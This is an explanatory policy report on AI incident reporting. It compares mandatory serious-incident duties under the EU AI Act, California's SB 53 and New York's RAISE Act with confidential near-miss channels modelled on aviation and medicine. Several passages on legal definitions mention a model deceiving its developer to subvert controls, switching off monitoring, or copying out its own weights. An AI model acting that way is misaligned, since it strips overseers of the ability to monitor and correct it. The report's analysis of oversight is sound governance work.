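# Two-tier AI incident reporting: serious harms to regulators, near misses to confidential channels

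## What a two-tier reporting regime is and why it has two channels

A two-tier reporting regime sets out what AI developers must report to outside bodies when something goes wrong, and what they may report in confidence. Its mandatory channel requires developers to report serious harm to a public authority by a deadline. Its near-miss channel takes voluntary, confidential reports of events that could have caused serious harm but did not, so that others can learn from them. Aviation and medicine have had versions of both channels for decades. AI has the beginnings of a mandatory channel in the European Union's AI Act and the laws of California and New York, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries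 on data to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing.

If a self-driving car runs a stop sign and kills a cyclist, the company responsible for the driving system must report the death within days, under its own name, to the authority named by law. The authority can then investigate, order changes or impose a fine.

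If the same car, with the same fault, runs the same sign when the junction is empty, nobody calls the police and no newspaper reports it. The only person who learns of it may well be an engineer reading the logs. In a two-tier regime, the engineer or the company can report it to the near-miss channel. The custodian (the body that receives, stores and analyzes the reports) removes the names, looks for similar reports from elsewhere and warns anyone whose cars might have the same fault.

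### Accountability and learning

An authority can use an incident report to hold a company responsible for what it did, and other companies can use it to avoid doing the same. *To Err Is Human* (2000), the US Institute of Medicine book that set out the two-channel design for American hospitals, says these purposes are compatible in principle but "difficult to satisfy simultaneously" in practice. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews nine safety-critical industries, likewise says that systems pursuing both are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite design choices.

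Reports used to hold companies accountable must name the company, since an authority cannot question or fine a company it cannot identify. They must also be mandatory, or the worst performers will stay silent while honest companies face the consequences of reporting. And they must be prompt, because the harm may still be going on and the evidence may not last. The Institute of Medicine expected that under mandatory reporting someone would investigate the most serious errors, hospitals would improve safety to avoid penalties and exposure, and every hospital would have to spend something on safety, so that careful hospitals were not at a disadvantage. Compulsion is also practical for deaths and serious injuries because, as the committee observed, they are "easy to identify and hard to conceal".

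Learning from incidents requires many reports. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and a separate estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. A system that collects only reports of deaths therefore misses nearly all incidents. Pooling reports across companies also matters, because a fault that appears once at one company looks like bad luck, and only someone who can see reports from many companies can notice that it keeps happening.

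Learning also depends on candor. According to the Institute of Medicine, much of a report's value lies in the narrative of what happened and in what circumstances. That narrative is also the part a company's lawyers would most want to trim from a report to a regulator.

### The argument for separate channels

The case for two channels runs roughly as follows.

1. Near misses and serious harms often have the same causes. Whether a cyclist happens to be at the junction is chance.
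2. Outsiders rarely see a near miss. A duty to report one is hard to enforce, because an authority cannot easily tell a company that had no near misses from a company that kept quiet about them.
3. The supply of near-miss reports therefore depends on the willingness of the people who know, and these are often the people who made the mistake.
4. Fear of punishment makes those people less willing.
5. Abolishing punishment across the board would remove the fear, but it would also remove accountability for deaths and serious injuries.
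6. So a regime should keep compulsion and penalties for serious harm, take them out of the channel for near misses, and hold the channels far enough apart that reporters believe the promise.

The case for a confidential channel depends heavily on the empirical claim that fear discourages reporting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in the 1970s, and NASA took over its operation because pilots were reluctant to report incidents to their own regulator. Wei and Heim list fear of identification, and of the reprisals or damage to reputation that could follow, as a primary reason individuals don't report. They add that the fear persists even in anonymous systems, where only the reporter knows who wrote the report. In medicine, a theme of the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* is that legitimate worries about liability discourage people from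 reporting errors.

Fear is clearly not the only reason people fail to report, though. American doctors report bad reactions to drugs voluntarily to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which does not regulate them and cannot punish them. The Institute of Medicine noted that observers still thought doctors underreported. Its committee listed other causes, which were that reporters hear nothing back, doubt that anyone uses the information, or do not know what counts as reportable. An experiment with paying for reports raised their number only while the payments lasted. When the US railroad regulator copied the aviation model, with NASA again as custodian, only 23 of some 800 railroad companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. Protection from punishment therefore seems close to necessary for a near-miss channel, but well short of sufficient.

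A reporting channel can be mandatory and still protect the people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, points to the EU's aviation rules, Regulation 376/2014, which combine mandatory and voluntary schemes with non-punitive treatment of reporters and compulsory removal of identifying details. The remaining obstacle to requiring near-miss reports is that failures to report are hard to detect, though detection is much easier where machines keep logs that an inspector can read.

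### The Institute of Medicine's recommendation

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, released *To Err Is Human* in late 1999. The book estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. At least a third of US states already had some system for reporting harmful events, but the systems differed, and the book called for a common one.

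Its Recommendation 5.1 called for a nationwide mandatory system in which state governments would collect standardized information about "adverse events that result in death or serious harm". Hospitals would report first and other care providers later. The federal health department would run the system in any state that declined to. Recommendation 5.2 said that the development of voluntary reporting "should be encouraged", focusing on errors that caused little or no harm. The committee wanted the two systems to operate separately. The public would see the results of analyses of individual mandatory reports, and the committee thought hospitals' requests for confidentiality and protection from liability were "inappropriate in this context". For voluntary reports, the law would prevent people suing a hospital from obtaining them.

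The committee considered a national voluntary system on the aviation model but decided not to propose one, so the report's two channels were less symmetrical than people who cite it as a precedent sometimes suggest. It decided against the system because several voluntary schemes for medication errors already existed, a universal scheme might attract more reports than anyone could handle, and no single group of analysts was likely to understand intensive care, home care and faulty equipment equally well. It saw two alternatives, a set of small specialized systems or intensive reporting from a rotating sample of hospitals, and thought a large investment was premature while the choice between them remained open. The concern about expertise also applies to general-purpose AI, which can fail in settings as different as a law office and a power station.

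The committee's interviews with 13 states also showed that few combined the reports from their accountability systems or looked for trends in them. In most states, the health department handled reports case by case, deciding whether to inspect and sometimes ordering a correction. This is what one would expect if systems built to assign responsibility are poor at learning. But the states themselves blamed a shortage of money and the thin, inconsistent content of the reports, and separating the channels doesn't fix either problem.

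### Confidential from the public, confidential from the regulator

People use "confidential" to mean either that a report is kept from the public or that a name is kept from the regulator. A company worried about its trade secrets or share price wants the first, while an engineer worried about a sanction wants the second. A regime can grant either without the other.

The Institute of Medicine found that Florida's hospital reporting system kept reports from the public but not from the state. The state could not release anything that identified a hospital or a patient, and it published only a statewide summary. The aviation system withholds reporters' identities from the FAA but publishes the events, without names, in alerts and in a monthly bulletin that at the time reached 85,000 readers. MedMARx, an online service for reporting hospitals' medication errors, protected hospitals from both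 regulatory and public scrutiny. Hospital staff reported anonymously, the service did not share the reports with the FDA, and only subscribing hospitals could see how they compared with others. The mandatory system that the Institute's committee recommended would have given hospitals neither of these protections.

These protections address different fears, so granting the wrong one does little to encourage reporting. Exempting reports from freedom-of-information requests will not reassure an engineer who expects the regulator to open a case. A company that reports to a custodian with no power to punish will still worry if a journalist can request the file.

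Hiding the reporter's identity from the regulator also has a drawback. Because the aviation system removes identities, airlines could not use it to find problems in their own operations. In 1997 the FAA started a demonstration program to address this. Employees report serious events to both the airline and the FAA, identifying the pilot and flight, and a committee of employee, airline and FAA representatives reviews each report. A regulator can therefore sometimes take part in the review, and the main concern then is how the law lets it use what it learns, rather than what is kept secret from it.

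### CSET's hybrid proposal for AI

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set out an early and detailed version of the idea for AI. It proposed a "federated" framework, in which one national authority sets minimum requirements and other agencies and private organizations adapt them. Organizations would have to report certain incidents and could voluntarily report others. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have a simple route of their own, which CSET calls citizen reporting. All reports would go to an independent outside body, and a separate agency would investigate the significant cases. Dividing reporting by type of reporter is common. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes duties to report as typically falling on businesses,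 while users and the public may report voluntarily.

In CSET's proposal, Dixon and Frase wanted a voluntary route mainly to catch events that fall outside the mandatory rules, and thought that offering it might soften resistance to those rules. Unlike the Institute of Medicine, they gave little weight to candor. They were rather skeptical of voluntary reporting and cited figures from New York, where a mandatory state system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period.

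That comparison is weaker evidence against a near-miss channel than it looks. The Joint Commission, which ran the voluntary system, also accredits hospitals and could put a hospital's accreditation on watch if it disliked the hospital's analysis of an event. The system collected mostly deaths and permanent injuries. So the figures cover voluntary reports of serious harm, made to an organization with power over the reporter, and under the two-channel argument such an arrangement should fail. The figures do support making reports of serious harm compulsory.

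In a follow-up, *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) extended mandatory reporting to near misses. They argued that a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome, and that a record of it can show what prevented the harm. They would keep voluntary reporting only for hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet produced any event. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by leading AI companies, argues instead that near misses and precursor events generally belong in voluntary information-sharing channels. Its members would have to report, so they have an obvious interest in keeping the duty narrow, but the Institute of Medicine's committee took the same position on near misses in 1999. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a voluntary reporting hub, inspired partly by the aviation system, for both confirmed harms and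 situations likely to cause them.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

Some of this disagreement is about words. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), provides the most widely borrowed definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, which includes near misses.

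Dixon and Frase object to this grouping. They define a near miss as an event that did no harm, either by luck or because someone or something intercepted it, and a hazard as a condition that could cause an accident. A flaw in a car's vision software is a hazard as soon as the company ships it, and becomes a near miss when the car runs a stop sign at an empty junction. The empty junction example is theirs, and other bodies would classify it differently.

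| Source of the definition | What its term covers | The car at the empty junction |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Harm that occurred | A hazard |
| Dixon and Frase, "AI incident" | Harm that occurred; as a shorthand, near misses too | A near miss, with a duty to report |
| Wei and Heim, "incident" | Harm events and near misses | An incident |
| AI Incident Database, "AI incident" | Alleged harm or near harm | An incident |
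| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Listed harms that occurred | Outside the definition |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm involving the most capable models | Outside the definition |

Because the definitions differ, two databases of "AI incidents" may be counting different things, and a company that promises to report every incident has promised much more under some definitions than under others. A shared reporting form does not resolve these differences. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's later template, designed for both mandatory and voluntary reporting. The template standardizes 29 items of information about an event but keeps the 2024 definitions, which class near misses as hazards.

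The statutes also don't cleanly separate harms from near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that one clause of California's definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In ordinary safety language that could be a near miss, but California requires the developer to report it.

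## What the serious-incident laws already require

A two-tier regime can build on existing duties to report serious incidents. The main ones for AI are two in the EU's AI Act, one in California's SB 53 and one in New York's RAISE Act, and all four belong to the mandatory channel. As of December 2026, developers must comply with only two of them, the duty in SB 53 and the AI Act's duty for the most capable general-purpose models. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The AI Act's other duty, for high-risk systems, applies to practically nobody before December 2027.

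### The EU definition of a serious incident

Both EU duties depend on the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a serious disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed
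- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers only harm that has already happened. One death is enough, and the system need not be its immediate cause. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumor and the doctor relies on it, the tool has plausibly led to the harm indirectly. Disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious, which may exclude many power cuts, since engineers can often restore supply within hours. The item on rights has no requirement of seriousness, so a recruitment tool that illegally screens out older applicants could qualify without physically hurting anyone. DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism of the definition for leaving many of its terms vague or undefined.

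### The duty for high-risk systems

The European Union's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, while a deployer is an organization that uses it. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used for sensitive purposes listed in the law, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

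The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and in any event within 15 days. The 15 days start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so the period may start for the company that built the system when a hospital or employer using it learns of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The EU lets providers file an incomplete report first and complete it later, which probably makes the two-day limit workable.

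After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. The report goes to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where the incident occurred. This channel serves accountability, since the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. It must also notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

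The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, changed who receives serious-incident reports from some companies. A provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, when the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. Providers of high-risk systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines also report to the AI Office. The AI Office then passes the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home country. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and AI for the administration of justice. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, presents the change as part of a move toward central enforcement. A frontier developer that sells its own hiring assistant now reports to one EU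 recipient instead of as many as 27.

Some products are partly or wholly exempt from Article 73 because other safety laws cover them. Makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under it, and report deaths and injuries under the medical-device rules. The same limit applies to providers of systems for the listed sensitive purposes if another EU law already gives them an equivalent reporting duty. Article 73 does not apply to products in the part of the Act's annexes that lists cars and aircraft, so if a self-driving car killed a cyclist, the death would fall under vehicle-safety law. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same part. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission must write requirements reflecting Article 73 into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.

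The penalty for not reporting a serious incident under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act depends on which authority supervises the company. The AI Office can fine companies it supervises up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. For other companies, each member state sets its own penalties, because Article 73 is not on the original Act's list of duties that carry this fine. Those penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

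### Whether the Omnibus delayed the high-risk duty

On a literal reading, Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, which is still the Act's general start date. A client alert, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives that date for all provisions that were not already in force and that the Omnibus had not postponed. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, to December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive purposes and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus did not postpone it by name.

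But the duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until that section applies, no system is legally high-risk, so the duty binds no provider.

The European Union also amended Article 111(2), so that the Act does not apply to high-risk systems that reach the market before Chapter III takes effect for them, unless their design changes significantly afterward. This exemption covers everything in the Act except its list of prohibited practices, so it includes Article 73, and it applies to nearly every system now on sale. It largely defeats the argument that a duty to report deaths need not wait for the classification rules because the list of high-risk uses is already public. The duty therefore seems to be formally in force but without practical effect until December 2027. Orrick gives the same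 later dates for high-risk obligations in general.

The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their national authorities. The second reason matters for incident reporting because those authorities are supposed to receive the reports.

The exemption will also outlast the delay. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that it covers a type and model of system, not each unit. A company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new obligations, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Any statistics drawn from the reports will therefore be incomplete. In 2029, two similar tools could cause the same injury, and only the maker of the newer one would have to report it.

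As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published final guidance on the duty either. Article 73 required the guidance by August 2, 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft, with a reporting template, until September 26. Its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until November 7. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, it still listed the guidance as under preparation. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026. The draft's definitions and examples are therefore provisional.

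### The duty for the most capable general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) applies to far fewer companies, but it has applied since August 2025. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article as requiring them to do this "without undue delay", reporting to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

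The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the relevant part of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. They also warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. The amended Act still exempts models that companies develop and put into service solely for scientific research, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Act required a report of the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future incidents.

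"Without undue delay" gives no number of days. The numbers come from Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with these models. Companies can sign the Code as a way of complying with the Act. Signatories promise an initial report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model's copying out its own weights
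- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

These reporting periods start when the company becomes aware that its model played a part in the incident. Under Article 73, the period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident itself. The difference could be weeks, since a developer may read about a hospital outage long before anyone traces it to the developer's model.

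The first report must include the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available material on the model's role, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know something, it records that. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, including a root cause analysis when it has one. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The European Commission counts an incident as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures, so the company has some influence over when the 60 days begin, although the regular updates limit what it could gain by delaying. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

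The Code has limited legal force. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that signing a code creates no presumption of compliance with the Act, though providers may rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A company that has not signed must still report under Article 55, but has no fixed deadline. A signatory that files on day eight instead of day five has broken a commitment, but the Commission would presumably have to show undue delay under Article 55 before fining it.

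The five-day deadline also fits the definition badly, because Article 3(49) does not list a cybersecurity breach among its harms, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions take priority over any competing reading. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred. But the drafters are unlikely to have set a deadline for an event that developers had no duty to report, and the theft might itself count as serious harm to property. The text doesn't settle the question, though reporting seems safer for a signatory.

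### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. A highly capable model trained with less computing falls outside the law, though a state department must advise each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the definitions.

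Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

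The second and fourth events depend on California's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from combinations with other software in which the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count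 as property damage.

The second event is open to interpretation. If a risk of more than 50 deaths partly comes true and injures ten people, a developer would probably argue that the risk hasn't materialized, while the attorney general could reply that the clause requires only "harm". The statute also defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in its whistleblower chapter extends to models below the computing threshold, and to tampering with or theft of weights that damages property without injuring anyone. That wider definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not expand what the company must report.

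The developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. Where an incident puts people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency.

The report can be very short. It needs the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later but does not have to, and the reporting section does not require a root-cause analysis or a final report.

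Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same mechanism. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Public reports could matter for the first and third events, because outsiders may see an injury before the developer connects it with a model. An outsider is unlikely to detect a model deceiving its developer.

A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to recover. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so. The office may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, and developers could then comply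 with the state law by following the federal rule.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers of frontier models to report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Companies that operate nationwide will probably follow the shortest deadline, because a developer that has told New York by the third day gains little by waiting until the fifteenth to tell California.

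### The duties compared

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Reporting clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some providers | Set by each member state; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises |
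| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; for signatories 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then four-weekly updates and a final report | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, any appropriate authority | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
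| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, from January 1, 2027 | Incident defined much as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws is the strictest for every event, so a company cannot satisfy them all by following just one. If a chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death, a signatory of the Code has 10 days to report it in Europe. California probably requires no report, since a single death counts there only if it results from interference with the weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk. Now suppose a model deceives its developer and switches off the monitoring, and an engineer notices before anything else happens. California requires a report within 15 days if the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Europe probably requires no report, because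 none of the listed harms has occurred.

The penalties differ even more than the definitions. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A company unsure whether an event qualifies therefore has much more reason to report it in the EU than in California.

### What the laws provide for near misses

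The AI Act does not appear to use the term "near miss", and its definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. Article 20 comes closest to covering them. It will require providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities when they learn that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not it has harmed anyone. A near miss could well reveal such a risk. But this is another mandatory report to a regulator, and the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains it.

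The Code of Practice does use the term, five times in its Safety and Security chapter. One use is the glossary's definition, "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The other four are in the commitments:

- Measure 1.3 gives near misses as an example of grounds for reassessing the company's safety framework (its written plan for managing systemic risk), if they suggest that the risks from a model are not acceptable.
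- Measure 2.1 requires companies to take information about near misses into account when they identify a model's risks.
- Measure 7.6 gives near misses as an example of grounds for updating the report on a model that the company files with the AI Office, if they materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.
- Measure 9.2 includes data on near misses among the patterns to report alongside a serious incident, where the company can reasonably assume a connection.

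None of these requires a company to report a near miss as such, but two of them can bring one to the AI Office's attention. Under Measure 9.2, the AI Office learns of near misses after a harm, as background to it. Under Measure 7.6, it can learn of them before any harm, because the company must send it the updated model report within five business days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why. So a signatory whose model nearly caused a disaster may have to explain this to the AI Office, which can fine it. But the company decides whether the near miss was grave enough to undermine its earlier case, and if the argument for separate channels is right, companies will probably decide that it rarely was.

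The Code encourages companies to keep the records that a near-miss channel would depend on. The European Commission notes in the recitals that information about the lead-up to an incident is often dispersed, and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they know an incident has happened, so it wants them to keep track of relevant information beforehand. The Code also lists anonymous reporting channels as one way to monitor a model after release, and active internal reporting channels as one sign of a healthy safety culture. Reports made through any of these channels would go to the company itself.

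SB 53 contains no general provision for near misses. Its only voluntary provision on incident reporting encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold. The event must still meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so the provision mostly covers deaths and injuries caused by less powerful models. The fourth event in that definition includes some near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues observed, but reporting those is compulsory.

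A different California provision comes closer to a confidential channel. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The office must set up a confidential way to submit these summaries and restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. A developer could describe a near miss in a summary, but the summaries are mandatory and cover assessments rather than events.

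The whistleblower provisions do little for near-miss reporting either. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An engineer reporting an ordinary mistake that a colleague caught in time may have neither to disclose. In Europe, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office in 2025 to open a dedicated channel where AI whistleblowers could communicate anonymously, because they thought existing protections had gaps. That channel would also be for disclosures about an employer, whereas much of the value of a near-miss channel comes from reports that employers are happy for their staff to make.

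These laws contain very little of a second tier. The Code supplies a usable definition and some reasons to keep records, and California has a secure way to receive sensitive documents. Neither provides a custodian that collects near misses from several companies and has no power to punish them. Such a custodian would be useful because Measures 1.3 and 7.6 of the Code refer to near misses involving a signatory's own model "or a similar model", which can include a competitor's. The Code gives signatories no way to learn of a competitor's near misses unless the competitor chooses to tell them.

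## Drawing the line between mandatory and voluntary reports

With few exceptions, current laws require a report only after a serious harm has happened. A legislature that wants mandatory reporting to cover more than this could require a report when harm could plausibly have occurred, when an event on a fixed list has occurred, or when a safeguard the developer named in advance has failed.

Whether a company must report a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction depends on the reporting threshold. A threshold of actual harm requires no report. A threshold of plausible harm requires one if the company accepts that a cyclist might well have been there. A fixed list requires one only if the regulator included missed stop signs. A threshold based on the company's safety assurances requires one if the company told the regulator before launch that its cars always stop, because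 the event disproves that assurance whether or not harm was plausible.

The thresholds also differ in who must apply them, how easily a developer can argue that an event falls below them, and how many reports they produce.

### Harm that occurred

If reports are mandatory only when actual harm occurs, the developer decides first whether an incident qualifies, but other people can often check the facts. Hospitals, police forces and grid operators, for example, keep their own records of deaths and blackouts. In the EU, organizations that use high-risk AI systems will eventually share the decision. Hennis (2026) notes in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires a hospital or employer using such a system to immediately tell the provider when it identifies a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

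The developer can still argue about causation and seriousness. The EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" leaves less room to dispute causation, but seriousness is harder to define, and guidance can change what counts as serious. Article 3(49) does not say that a breach of fundamental-rights obligations must be serious. But according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems would count only breaches that interfere significantly, and on a large scale, with rights in the EU Charter. The draft's examples include credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions, and biometric systems that frequently misidentify people from certain backgrounds. The developer of a hiring tool that unlawfully rejected one applicant would presumably not have to report it.

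This threshold produces few reports because serious harm is a small share of what goes wrong. That suits an authority with few investigators, but it means the authority learns of a fault only after it has hurt somebody.

### Harm that could plausibly have occurred

The OECD's 2024 definitions include a "serious AI hazard", meaning an event that could plausibly lead to a death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights or a comparable harm. A law could require developers to report such hazards.

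Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, considers this option for a mandatory American regime and rejects it. Ortega accepts that the definition captures near misses. Ortega finds it too broad, since it covers intellectual property, for instance, but thinks this would be easy to fix. The main objection is that the definition doesn't give staff a clear procedure for deciding whether to report. In Ortega's example, a developer realizes that someone will use its system to amplify an attack that floods a water treatment plant's network with traffic. The developer's incident team must decide whether this could plausibly lead to a listed harm, and may have nobody on call who understands cyberattacks or water plants.

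A developer applying this test is judging harm that did not happen, so a regulator cannot check the judgment against hospital records or police files. To dispute it, the regulator would have to show that the harm had been plausible, relying mostly on the developer's own information. This makes it easy for a developer to argue that an event falls below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The number of reports would also depend on how cautious each company is. A cautious company might send hundreds a year and a confident one none, and the regulator could not tell from the totals which company had the safer models.

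### A fixed list of events

Older safety regulators rely heavily on lists of reportable events, and Ortega collects several American examples. The National Transportation Safety Board must be told about any in-flight fire, any crew member too ill or injured to do their job, and any turbine engine that throws out debris other than through the exhaust. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health when an organism escapes containment, even if no one came close to falling ill. Nuclear plants must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when certain emergency systems switch on, even if those safeguards work.

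Nuclear operators may have to report an event even if it caused no harm. In 2024, one plant's secondary containment, which helps keep radioactive material in if the reactor core melts, was out of action for eight hours. The operator had to report this, although there was no sign that the core would melt.

With a list of reportable events, the regulator does most of the judging in advance, and the company only has to check whether an event is on the list. It is hard for the company to argue that reporting a listed event is not mandatory, and the regulator can raise or lower the number of reports by editing the list. However, the company does not have to report an unlisted event, or justify leaving it out, even if the event is alarming.

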